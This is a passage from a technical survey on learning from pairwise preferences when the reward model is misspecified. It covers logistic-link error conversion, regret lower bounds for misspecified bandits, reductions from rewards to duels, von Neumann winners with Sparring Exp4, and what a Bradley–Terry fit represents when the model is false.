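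At the flat end of the logistic curve, a reward difference of 4 gives a win probability of 98.2%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. A model that confuses the two is off by one unit of reward but only 1.1 percentage points of probability. Near an even match, a one-unit error moves the win probability from 50% to 73%, which a modest set of comparisons would be enough to detect.

Part of this is a problem of sample size. Estimating a reward difference of 5 to a given precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons as estimating a difference of 0, but a learner can collect them. More comparisons from the same distribution do not, however, reduce model error.

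In the other direction, from rewards to win probabilities, the link shrinks errors. *Neural Dueling Bandits* uses the fact that the logistic slope never exceeds one quarter. If a reward class contains a function within 0.05 of the true reward for every response, that function's reward differences are within 0.1 of the true ones, its win probabilities within 0.025 and its margins within 0.05. Such a class has at most the misspecification level of the worked example. A good approximation of the reward therefore guarantees a good preference model, but the converse can fail.

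The table below converts the squared-error budgets from the worked example into root-mean-square errors over the pairs the learner draws. The reward columns use the full factor $\kappa$, the worst case. The factor is closer to 4 for evenly matched pairs.

| Class | Margin | Win probability | Reward difference, $B = 1$ | Reward difference, $B = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
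| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.13 | 3.8 |

The misspecified class still determines reward differences to within about an eighth of a unit on average when $B = 1$. When $B = 5$, the guarantee allows an error of 3.8 although no difference exceeds 5, so it barely constrains the size of rewards.

The logistic link inflates reward regret less than it inflates errors in reward estimates. The general inequality quoted earlier, that reward regret is at most $\kappa$ times best-response regret, is loose for this link. The best response has at least as much reward as whatever the learner draws, so only non-negative reward differences matter, and over that range the logistic curve lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. The factor $\kappa$ can therefore be replaced by $B/(\Phi(B) - \tfrac12)$, which is 4.3 at $B = 1$ and 10.1 at $B = 5$. A learner that often picks responses far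 below the best loses those comparisons nearly every time, which raises its best-response regret. The factor of 150 matters when the fitted reward's numerical value is used directly, for instance when a developer averages it over prompts or weighs it against another objective.

All these conversions assume that the logistic link is correct. In the earlier example with a linear link, a reward difference of 0.4 produced a win probability of 0.7. Even if an oracle predicted that probability perfectly, inverting the logistic link would give a difference of 0.85. If no reward function generates the preferences, there is no true reward to recover, but the regret bound in terms of preferences still holds.

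## The least regret that model error can cost

MinMaxDB's regret bound for a misspecified class contains a term proportional to $T$. Lower bounds for learners that observe numerical rewards suggest that such a term is unavoidable, not a weakness of the algorithm or the proof. In the worst case, a small error in the model forces a much larger loss in every round. The main constructions behind these lower bounds also work for learners that see only comparisons.

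### A single wrong arm

These results mostly concern linear bandits, in which each action, or arm, has $d$ known features and the learner assumes that the expected reward is a fixed weighted sum of them. If the assumption holds, the best algorithms have regret of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, however many arms there are. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) ignores the features, estimates the expected reward of each of the $N$ arms separately, and has regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

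*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with the optimal rate on all exactly linear problems has regret proportional to $T$ on some problem where a single arm departs from the linear model. The proof starts from an exactly linear problem with about $\sqrt T$ arms. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ allows only about $\sqrt T$ plays of inferior arms in total, so the learner plays at least one of these arms only a few times on average. The proof then raises that arm's reward until the arm is the best. The learner can notice the change only by playing the arm, which it rarely does, so with constant probability it continues as before and loses a fixed amount in almost every round.

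UCB still has sublinear regret on the theorem's altered problem, of order $T^{3/4}$ with $\sqrt T$ arms. Algorithms that learn quickly on linear problems do so by ruling out arms they have barely tried, which also makes them miss an arm that doesn't fit the linear model. The arm that must be altered to make an algorithm fail depends on the algorithm, so two optimal algorithms may fail on different problems.

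OFUL, a well-known algorithm, can fail with only two arms. It keeps a confidence region for the weights and plays the arm that looks best under the most favourable weights in the region. Ghosh and colleagues consider two arms whose single features are 1 and 2. Suppose their rewards are $-1$ and $-0.9$ (invented numbers). Any mixture of data from the two arms yields a negative weight, which ranks the first arm higher. OFUL therefore settles on the first arm and loses 0.1 per round for ever.

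### A small error in every arm

In Ghosh and colleagues' proof, the altered arm's reward may be far from its predicted value. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies the case where the linear model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every arm. They adapt an argument of Du and colleagues (2019) and first remove the noise, so that trying an arm once reveals its reward exactly.

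High-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. One can choose $k$ vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products are at most $c$ in size, provided $d \ge 8\log k / c^2$. Let these be the features of $k$ arms. One arm has reward $\delta$ and the rest have reward zero. A linear model whose weight vector is $\delta$ times the good arm's features predicts $\delta$ for that arm, which is correct, and at most $c\delta$ in size for any other. If $c = \varepsilon/\delta$, the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere. But an equally good model exists whichever arm has the reward, so the features give no hint about where to look, and finding the arm takes $(k+1)/2$ trials on average. The largest reward that can be hidden in this way is

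$$\delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{8\log k}}.$$

The learner can avoid losing much more than this by trying roughly $4d\log\log d + 16$ well-chosen arms, fitting a linear model by least squares and picking the arm with the highest prediction. The prediction for an untried arm is a weighted combination of observed rewards, each of which may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. Choosing the arms well keeps the combined error below $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$, so the selected arm is within $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. For noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT\log(kT)} + \varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\log T$ and show that it is tight up to logarithmic factors when the number of arms is comparable to the number of rounds.

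For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is about 0.32 per round, on a scale where the best and worst arms differ by at most 1. An error of one hundredth of the scale can therefore cause a loss of about a third of the scale per round. This figure leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter a lot here. With four million arms, the formula above gives a hidden reward of only 0.029, while the least-squares method guarantees an arm within 0.91 of the best. The theory determines how the loss grows with $\varepsilon$ and $d$ much more precisely than it determines the loss itself.

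Ordinary regression has a mean squared error of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$ after $n$ observations, with no factor of $d$ on the model error. This error is averaged over the same distribution that the data came from, so one badly predicted arm in four million barely changes it. A bandit learner's regret is instead measured against the best arm, which may be the badly predicted one.

The loss is linear in $T$ only while untried arms remain. A learner with time to play every arm repeatedly can ignore the features and use UCB. This doesn't help when the arms are all the possible answers to a prompt, because no learner will ever try them all.

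With few actions but many contexts, the loss depends on the number of actions $K$ instead of $d$. Krishnamurthy and colleagues state lower bounds for algorithms based on regression oracles that match the upper bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$ up to constants. So when rewards are observed, a sharper analysis of these algorithms cannot remove the factor $\sqrt K$.

### From rewards to comparisons

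A learner that sees only who won a duel would seem to have a harder task than one that sees rewards. A reduction makes this precise by turning any duelling learner into a learner for ordinary bandits. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (2016) credits the idea to Ailon and colleagues (2014). Whenever the duelling learner asks for a duel between $a$ and $b$, pull both arms, declare the one with the higher reward the winner, and settle ties with a fair coin. Suppose that rewards are either 0 or 1, with means $r(a)$ and $r(b)$. Arm $a$ wins outright when it pays 1 and $b$ pays 0, and it wins half the ties, so its probability of winning is

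$$r(a)\big(1-r(b)\big) + \tfrac12\Big[r(a)r(b) + \big(1-r(a)\big)\big(1-r(b)\big)\Big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

This is the linear link, so the duelling learner behaves as it would in real duels. Each duel uses two pulls, and the bandit learner's regret over $2T$ pulls equals the duelling learner's reward regret over $T$ duels. Under a linear link, reward regret is twice best-response regret, the same factor of two as in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026). If a duelling learner had less regret than a bandit lower bound permits, the bandit learner built from it would violate that bound.

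Theorists have mainly used the reduction where the model is correct. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), for instance, derives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for duels from the one for ordinary bandits. The following derivation extends the reduction to misspecified rewards. If some function in the reward class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every arm, its reward differences are within $2\varepsilon$ of the true ones. The linear link halves that error, so the win probabilities are misspecified by at most $\varepsilon$. The lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues for exact rewards also holds for binary ones, because a learner given an exact reward between 0 and 1 can produce a binary one by tossing a biased coin. Up to logarithms, a duelling learner with a linear link must therefore also lose about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$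 per round in the worst case, if there are at least a few times as many arms as rounds.

The reduction requires both pulls to face the same expected rewards, so in a contextual problem every context would have to appear twice. The lower bound with the factor $\sqrt K$ would therefore need a separate proof for duels. The reduction also transfers only impossibility results from rewards to duels, so an algorithm that does well with rewards may have no counterpart for duels.

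### What changes with a logistic link

The binary construction simulates duels with a linear link, so it does not settle what is possible under a Bradley–Terry model, whose link is logistic. The guarantee of a learner that relies on the logistic link would not apply to these duels. Such a learner could do poorly on them and still do very well on real Bradley–Terry comparisons.

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, avoid this problem by changing the noise. They add independent Gumbel noise to each reward. The difference between two such draws is logistic, so the comparison is exactly Bradley–Terry. They prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for correctly specified linear rewards. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) proves a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ with a Bradley–Terry link,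 without using observed rewards. Both bounds are sublinear because they describe the regret from learning a correct model.

The linear loss from model error also occurs under the logistic link. Gumbel noise would be enough to show this, because a learner that sees exact rewards can add the noise itself. A direct argument, adapted here from the hidden-arm construction, is simpler and works for any link. Let one of $k$ responses have reward $\delta$ and the others zero. A duel between two zero-reward responses is then a fair coin toss, so the learner learns nothing from it. The learner can try at most $2T$ responses in $T$ duels, so if $k \ge 4T$ and the good response is in a random position, it misses that response with probability at least one half. If it does, its regret is $2\delta$ per duel, so its expected reward regret is at least $\delta T$.

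For a million duels, four million responses and $d = 1{,}000$ features, a reward error of 0.01 allows $\delta = 0.029$. The best model in the class predicts every win probability to within half a percentage point, because the logistic link shrinks errors, but the learner still loses at least 0.029 in reward per duel on average.

Ghosh and colleagues' argument adapts in the same way. If the learner almost never enters a response in a duel, that response can become the best one without the learner noticing.

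### When the loss disappears

The constructions work by making the best action indistinguishable from the rest. If the best action is better than the others by a large enough margin, a learner can identify it despite a small model error. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) defines $\Delta$ as the smallest positive gap between the best action and any other, over all rounds. If the misspecification level is below about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, the paper's algorithm has regret of order $d^2/\Delta$ with high probability, however long it runs. Above that level, a lower bound adapted from Lattimore and colleagues shows that efficient learning is impossible in general. The threshold makes sense because extrapolation can magnify an error of $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which must stay below $\Delta$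 to preserve the ranking of the actions.

If the learner refits on everything it has seen, even a small model error eventually makes its confidence intervals useless. Zhang and colleagues show that an error of $\varepsilon$ widens the confidence radius by $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations. Their algorithm therefore learns only from rounds in which its prediction is still uncertain. It keeps about $d^2/\Delta^2$ rounds and discards the rest.

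For $d = 1{,}000$ and a gap of 0.1, the threshold $\Delta/\sqrt d$ is about 0.003. With the theorem's constants for binary rewards included, it is nearer 0.000005, which few models could meet. Because $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in any round, a single prompt with two almost equally good answers can also bring the threshold close to zero, even though confusing those answers would add almost no regret.

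Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, relax the requirement differently. They let the model be wrong about poor actions as long as it is accurate near the best one. If $f_0$ is the true reward function, with maximum $f_0^{\max}$, some linear function $f$ must satisfy

$$|f(x) - f_0(x)| \;\le\; \rho\,\big(f_0^{\max} - f_0(x)\big)$$

for every action $x$ and some $\rho < 1$. The error is then zero at the best action and $f$ has the same maximiser as $f_0$. Under this condition LinUCB, which is another name for OFUL, has regret of order $\sqrt T/(1-\rho)$ up to logarithms and factors of $d$, with no change to the way it chooses actions. In any round the model error is at most $\rho$ times that round's regret $r$. If the regret according to the linear function is $m$, then $r \le m + \rho r$, and hence $r \le m/(1-\rho)$.

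The proof needs $\rho$ to be below $1/(8d)$ divided by the square root of a logarithm in $T$. With $d = 10$ features, $T = 10^6$ rounds and the remaining constants set to 1, the limit is about 0.0037. The model's error on an action that is 0.5 worse than the best must then be less than 0.002. Liu and colleagues conjecture that some new algorithm could work for any $\rho$ below 1. If they are right, a reward model would only have to be accurate about good answers, which is much more plausible than accuracy everywhere.

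Both positive results assume observed rewards, and the reduction does not carry them over to duels.

### Learning without knowing the error

A learner can tune its exploration to the misspecification level only if it knows that level. The level is hard to estimate directly because it depends on the true rewards of untried actions. An early algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues samples $d+1$ arms, tests whether their rewards fit a linear model, and then commits to OFUL or UCB. The test works when the model is wrong about most arms, but it usually misses a single deviating arm, as their impossibility theorem implies it must.

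Foster and colleagues run only about $\log T$ of the differently tuned copies mentioned earlier and use a master algorithm to choose among them. For linear rewards, the combined learner achieves regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T + \varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ without being given $\varepsilon$, even if an adversary fixes the contexts and action sets in advance. This result answered a question that Lattimore and colleagues had left open.

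Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a single learner, Safe-FALCON, but assume that contexts are independent draws from one distribution. Safe-FALCON is based on FALCON+ and, like it, explores less in each successive epoch. While its exploration parameter is larger than $\varepsilon$, regret falls as fast as it would under realizability. When the two are comparable, regret per round is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K$. After that, regret may rise again, as it did in the oscillating simulation, so Safe-FALCON keeps testing for a drop in average reward. Once it detects one, it returns to an earlier policy that performed well and stays in this cautious mode permanently. It needs only an offline regression oracle, and when the model is correct, it avoids the extra factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ in regret that a master algorithm would add.

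*Taming the Monster Every Context* generalizes the offline approach to large action sets and to rewards that depend on features through a known link function. Its algorithm calls the oracle about $\log T$ times, or $\log\log T$ times if $T$ is known in advance, and its main theorem extends to misspecified models, corrupted rewards and shifting contexts. Saha and Gopalan point out that the outcome of a Bradley–Terry duel also has a known link function, with the difference between the two responses' features in place of the features themselves. They use this only to estimate the weights. A learner rewarded whenever the first response beat the second could do well by choosing a terrible second response.

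The proofs for these methods for misspecified models all assume observed rewards. The master algorithm and Safe-FALCON's test both depend on the average reward, which would be unavailable if the learner saw only comparisons. MinMaxDB draws both responses from the same distribution, so the first wins half the time on average, regardless of their quality. A version for duels would need another score, for instance from regularly comparing the learner's responses with those of a fixed reference policy. That score can be misleading if the preferences contain a cycle, because a policy may consistently beat the reference and still lose to most of the alternatives.

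## Competing with the best policy without a true model

Model error can greatly increase regret when regret compares the learner with the best response in every context. Dudík and colleagues use policy regret, which compares the learner only with the best single policy in a class $\Pi$, such as all decision trees of a certain size. Their algorithms don't fit a preference model, so they need no assumption that such a model is correct.

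### The von Neumann winner

When preferences contain a cycle, every response may lose to some other response. Dudík and colleagues therefore aim for a random mixture, which they call a von Neumann winner. For a single context with margins $P(a,b)$, it is a probability distribution $w$ over responses such that

$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a,b) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every response } b.$$

A von Neumann winner always exists, by the same minimax argument that guarantees MinMaxDB a suitable sampling distribution.

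The mixture can look odd. For example, if $a$ beats $b$ 80% of the time, but $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$ only 60% of the time, the margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the winner plays $a$ and $b$ 20% of the time each and $c$ 60%.

A simpler criterion is to choose the Borda winner, the response that does best against a uniformly random opponent. Here that is $a$, because it beats $b$ so heavily. But adding three exact copies of $c$ to the list makes $b$ the Borda winner, although no preferences have changed. The von Neumann winner only splits $c$'s weight among the copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this stability crucial, since a large policy class may contain many policies that behave identically.

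Treating each policy as a single action extends the definition to contexts. The margin of policy $\pi$ over policy $\rho$ is the average of $P(\pi(x),\rho(x))$ over contexts and preference matrices. A von Neumann winner is a mixture of policies that no policy in $\Pi$ beats on this average.

Policies can form a cycle even if a reward function describes the preferences in every context. For example, the rankings of three policies on three equally common kinds of prompt could match the three annotators' rankings of responses in the earlier example. Each policy would then beat the next on two of the three kinds of prompt.

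Dudík and colleagues looked for cycles in simulated comparisons of search rankers, using a model of user clicks to decide the winners. As they sampled larger sets of rankers, the probability that one ranker beat all the others fell rapidly. But in over a million sampled preference matrices, no von Neumann winner mixed more than five rankers, and the vast majority used one or three.

### Sparring copies of Exp4

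Exp4 is an algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits. It keeps a weight for every policy in $\Pi$, draws an action by weighted vote, and raises the weights of policies that recommended successful actions. Its total payoff stays close to that of the best policy in $\Pi$, even if an adversary chooses the payoffs.

Dudík and colleagues run two copies against each other. In each round, one copy picks $a_t$ and the other picks $b_t$. The first receives the outcome $o_t$ as its payoff, and the second receives $-o_t$. The guarantee against adversarial payoffs is essential because each copy's opponent changes as it learns.

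The regret bound follows from adding the two copies' guarantees. Let $B$ be the most by which either copy can fall short of a fixed policy, including sampling noise. For every $\pi \in \Pi$,

$$\sum_t o_t \ge \sum_t P_t(\pi(x_t),b_t) - B, \qquad -\sum_t o_t \ge \sum_t P_t(\pi(x_t),a_t) - B.$$

The outcomes cancel in the sum, which leaves

$$\tfrac12\sum_t \big[P_t(\pi(x_t),a_t) + P_t(\pi(x_t),b_t)\big] \;\le\; B.$$

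The left-hand side, maximised over $\pi$, is the policy regret. With Exp4.P, a variant whose guarantee holds with high probability, $B$ is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$, which is the optimal rate. The argument does not rely on predicting who will win a duel, so it does not require realizability. It also holds if an adversary picks the contexts and preference matrices.

The drawback is that each copy needs a weight for every member of the class, which would be $5\times10^{21}$ weights for the class size in the earlier numerical example.

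### Exploring first and calling an oracle

Dudík and colleagues' other two algorithms replace the list with a policy-optimisation oracle and do all their exploration first. Saha and Krishnamurthy describe this approach as epsilon-greedy, though that name usually refers to methods that mix random exploration into every round.

For $m$ rounds, the learner duels pairs chosen uniformly at random. From each duel it builds an estimated preference matrix in which the entry for the pair it tried is $K^2$ times the outcome and every other entry is zero. The factor $K^2$ compensates for the pairs it did not try, so every entry is correct on average. The learner can use the same data to estimate the margin between any two policies, with an error of order $K\sqrt{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$ for all pairs of policies at once.

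The remaining step is to find a von Neumann winner for the estimated margins. If the opponent's mixture is fixed, each response in each recorded context has a known estimated margin against it, so finding the best reply is a cost-sensitive classification problem that the oracle can solve. In SparringFPL, two players repeatedly use the oracle to reply to each other's accumulated past choices, with some random noise added. The average of one player's choices approximates a von Neumann winner. ProjectedGD instead improves one player's mixture by taking small gradient steps against the opponent's best replies.

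After exploring, the learner draws both responses from the mixture it has found. Exploration may cost a constant amount in each of $m$ rounds, and the estimation error costs $K\sqrt{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$ in each remaining round. Balancing the two gives policy regret of order

$$K^{2/3}\,T^{2/3}\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)^{1/3}.$$

With $K = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta) = 50$, and ignoring constants, Sparring Exp4 has policy regret of about 0.02 per round, and the methods that explore first have about 0.17. The number of oracle calls is polynomial but large, at about $6\times10^{10}$ for SparringFPL and $10^{11}$ for ProjectedGD by the same estimate. The final mixture may contain as many policies as there were calls.

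For language models, even a modest mixture is a problem. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that storing and running all past versions of a model is prohibitive. They propose a training method whose final policy converges to the equilibrium, so it doesn't need an average over earlier versions. This makes the winner easier to compute once the preferences are known, but the learner still has to learn them.

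### A barrier for oracle methods

For ordinary bandits whose contexts and losses are random draws, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) had already achieved regret of order $\sqrt T$ with a policy-optimisation oracle. Saha and Krishnamurthy show that their proof technique does not extend to duels. It relies on an estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi)$ of every policy's regret that satisfies, after $t$ rounds,

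$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \le 2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi) + \frac{c_0}{\sqrt t}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi) \le 2\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) + \frac{c_0}{\sqrt t}.$$

The factor $c_0$ depends on quantities such as the number of actions and the size of the class, and it depends at most logarithmically on $t$. In a duel, the natural definition of $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)$ is the margin by which the strongest opponent in $\Pi$ beats $\pi$.

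Saha and Krishnamurthy's counterexample has a single context and three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the preference matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & h \\ 0 & -h & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Action $a$ always beats $b$ and ties with $c$, so a learner that always plays $a$ has no regret. Action $c$ loses only to $b$, by the small unknown margin $h$, so its regret is $h$. To estimate $h$, the learner has to duel $b$ against $c$. Each such duel adds one half to the learner's regret, because $a$ would have beaten $b$ and tied with $c$.

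We compare two versions of the problem, with margins $h = c_0/\sqrt T$ and $h = 8c_0/\sqrt T$. After $T$ rounds, the inequalities imply that the estimated regret of $c$ is at most $3c_0/\sqrt T$ in the version with the smaller margin and at least $3.5c_0/\sqrt T$ in the other, so the learner can tell from the estimate which version it is in. But only duels between $b$ and $c$ provide evidence about this, and each duel is a toss of a slightly biased coin. Distinguishing two biases that differ by $7c_0/\sqrt T$ takes on the order of $T/c_0^2$ tosses. Any algorithm with such estimates must therefore have regret of order $T/c_0^2$ in one of the versions.

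With a million rounds and $c_0 = 1$, for instance, $b$ beats $c$ either 50.05% or 50.4% of the time. By a standard sample-size calculation, telling these apart with a 5% error rate in each direction takes about 220,000 duels, which add 110,000 in regret. With $c_0 = 10$, the regret from telling them apart falls to about 1,100, less than the $c_0\sqrt T = 10{,}000$ that one would hope to achieve. The barrier therefore concerns long runs, in which regret proportional to $T$ eventually exceeds any multiple of $\sqrt T$.

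Ordinary bandits don't have this problem because a learner can estimate an action's reward by playing that action, and repeatedly playing a nearly optimal action adds little regret. In a duel, the regret of a nearly optimal action may depend on its margin against a terrible action.

The result leaves open whether some other efficient algorithm exists. A learner in this example doesn't need to know $h$, since it can always play $a$. Sparring Exp4 also does well here, and it needs negligible computation because there are only three policies. Saha and Krishnamurthy call the result "a somewhat weak form of hardness". It rules out accurately estimating every policy's regret, which the known oracle methods for ordinary bandits with random losses rely on.

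One could instead have two oracle-based bandit learners play against each other. Each would face a changing opponent, so it would need a regret bound that holds for adversarial losses. For a decade, the best such bounds for oracle-based learners were of order $T^{2/3}$. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) reduces this to $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$, up to a logarithmic factor, without assuming realizability. The theorem does assume that contexts are drawn independently from a distribution the learner can sample, and that the adversary fixes all the loss functions before play begins.

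Sparring violates the condition on the adversary, because each copy's losses depend on an opponent that has reacted to earlier duels. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's single-round inequality holds for any loss function, so an extension to sparring is conceivable, but their final comparison with the best policy relies on the losses being fixed in advance. A brief literature search found no oracle-efficient algorithm with policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ for duels.

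### General preference models still assume a true model

Some recent work on language models also gives up the reward function, but in a different way. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, let the win probability $p^*(x,a,a')$ be any function of the prompt and the two responses, so cycles are allowed. The learner seeks the equilibrium of a game between two policies with the payoff

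$$J(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\big[p^*(x,a,a')\big] - \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $a$ comes from $\pi$ and $a'$ from $\pi'$. The Kullback–Leibler terms, averaged over prompts, penalise each policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The equilibrium is a von Neumann winner with this penalty added, and a larger $\eta$ weakens the penalty.

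Although the model need not come from a reward, Ye and colleagues still assume that $p^*$ belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal P$. Given a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, their method fits a model by maximum likelihood and keeps every model in $\mathcal P$ whose total squared difference from the fit on the data is at most $\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff over the remaining models and all opposing policies. The assumption allows $p^*$ to be among the remaining models, and if it is, the worst case is a valid lower bound on the true payoff. The resulting policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the comparisons that matter.

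Without realizability, the lower bound can be wrong. The allowed total difference does not grow with $n$, so the bound tightens as data accumulate even if the fitted model never approaches the truth. Suppose $\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta) = 50$ and the fit has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 in win probability. After 20,000 comparisons, its total squared distance from the truth reaches 50, and with more comparisons the true model would fail the test even if it were added to the class.

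*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption and obtains regret of order $\log T$, compared with the $\sqrt T$ it attributes to Ye and colleagues. In each round, its algorithm draws one response from the equilibrium policy of the current fitted model and the other from $\pi_0$, then refits the model. The algorithm doesn't need deliberate exploration because the penalty keeps the probability of any response under every candidate for the optimal policy within a factor of $e^{\eta}$ of its probability under $\pi_0$. Comparisons that include a response from $\pi_0$ therefore give some information about all the candidates. The regret bound contains the same factor $e^\eta$, which is about 148 at $\eta = 5$ and 22,000 at $\eta = 10$.

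This rate is not directly comparable with the duelling results, because Wu and colleagues count regret only for the learned policy and not for the responses from $\pi_0$. Policy regret would count both responses, and if some policy in $\Pi$ clearly beats $\pi_0$, drawing one response from $\pi_0$ in every round could add regret proportional to $T$. The logarithmic rate also depends on the fitted model's squared error shrinking over time. If no model in the class is correct, that error stays above some positive level, and the same argument allows a fixed amount of regret per round.

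Dropping the reward function makes realizability more plausible. Ye and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models and general preference models from the same starting models on the same data, then tested them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers. On reasoning tasks, the general preference model raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.7% with Gemma-2B and from 87.8% to 94.8% with LLaMA3-8B. On the difficult chat comparisons, accuracy hardly changed, staying at about 41% with Gemma-2B and 65% with LLaMA3-8B. The Bradley–Terry form therefore seems to explain some of the errors but leave many unexplained.

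### When the best policy in the class is poor

Policy regret does not require a true model, but it compares the learner only with policies in $\Pi$, so it is a weak standard when those policies are poor. Suppose half of all prompts call for code and half for prose, and the right kind of answer beats the wrong kind 90% of the time. Suppose also that every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on the prompt's length, which is unrelated to the kind of answer the prompt calls for. These policies all tie, so a learner that follows any of them has zero expected policy regret. A policy that always gave the right kind of answer would beat the learner 70% of the time. Adding that policy to $\Pi$ would raise the learner's regret from zero to 0.4 per round.

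The regret bound of sparring Exp4 grows slowly with the size of the policy class. Squaring the number of policies doubles $\ln|\Pi|$ and raises the bound by only about 41%. But it also squares the number of weights, so the lack of an efficient algorithm limits the size of the class and so weakens the guarantee. With an oracle, a learner could use a class large enough to contain good policies, if the oracle's problem remained solvable for that class.

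A rich class doesn't remove the averaging over contexts. A policy that wins 60% of its duels on nine tenths of prompts and loses every duel on the remaining tenth has an average margin of $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.08$, so it still beats its rival overall. The margin also doesn't measure how much harm a lost duel does, so a dangerous answer counts the same as a slightly clumsy one.

Without transitivity, a learner with no regret against a class that contains an unbeatable policy may still lose badly to a policy outside the class. Take the three-action matrix again with $h = 0.9$, and let $\Pi$ contain only the policies that always play $a$ or always play $c$. No action beats $a$, and a learner that always plays $c$ has zero policy regret because $c$ ties with $a$. But an opponent outside the class can play $b$, which beats $c$ 95% of the time. If a reward function generated these preferences,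 the tie would mean that $a$ and $c$ had equal rewards, so any response that beat one would also beat the other.

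## Fitting Bradley–Terry when the link is wrong or no reward exists

Developers of reward models fit a Bradley–Terry model to a set of comparisons by maximum likelihood, whether or not the model is true. They rarely run a duelling algorithm or look for a von Neumann winner. To see what such a fit represents when the model is false, suppose comparisons are unlimited and each response may have any reward. Any error then comes from the Bradley–Terry form itself. A reward class that is too small causes further errors.

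### The fit matches win rates

Take a single prompt. Let $q(a,b) = q(b,a)$ be the share of comparisons between responses $a$ and $b$, and write $\Lambda$ for the logistic function, to distinguish it from the true link $\Phi$. The fit maximises the expected log-likelihood

$$L(r) = \sum_{a<b} q(a,b)\Big[p^*(a,b)\log\Lambda\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + p^*(b,a)\log\Lambda\big(r(b)-r(a)\big)\Big].$$

The derivative of $\log\Lambda(z)$ is $1-\Lambda(z)$. Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $r(a)$ to zero therefore gives, for every response $a$,

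$$\sum_b q(a,b)\,\Lambda\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b q(a,b)\,p^*(a,b).$$

The left-hand side is how often the fitted model predicts that $a$ wins, and the right-hand side is how often it wins in the data. Because $L$ is concave, this condition determines the fit up to a constant, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses and no group always beats the rest.

The fit therefore matches one total for each response, not each win probability. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, matching the totals gives the correct win probability for every pair. Otherwise the fit can be far off on individual pairs, and the errors depend on $q$.

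### When the order is right anyway

If all pairs are equally common, $q$ cancels. Adding a comparison of $a$ with itself, which contributes one half to each side, turns the condition into

$$G\big(\hat r(a)\big) = \sum_b p^*(a,b), \qquad G(t) = \sum_b \Lambda\big(t-\hat r(b)\big).$$

Because $G$ is increasing and is the same for every response, the fit ranks responses by their average win rates, which is the Borda order. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this equivalence for finite datasets with equal numbers of votes for each pair, and credits it to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024).

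The Borda order is correct whenever a true reward and an increasing link generate the preferences. A response with a higher reward does better against every opponent, so it also does better on average. A developer who compares all pairs equally often can use the wrong link and still rank the responses correctly.

The sizes of the rewards may still be wrong. In the earlier example with a linear link and rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, a logistic fit to uniform comparisons gives neighbouring responses a reward gap of 0.97. It predicts win probabilities of 72.5% and 87.5% instead of the true 70% and 90%.

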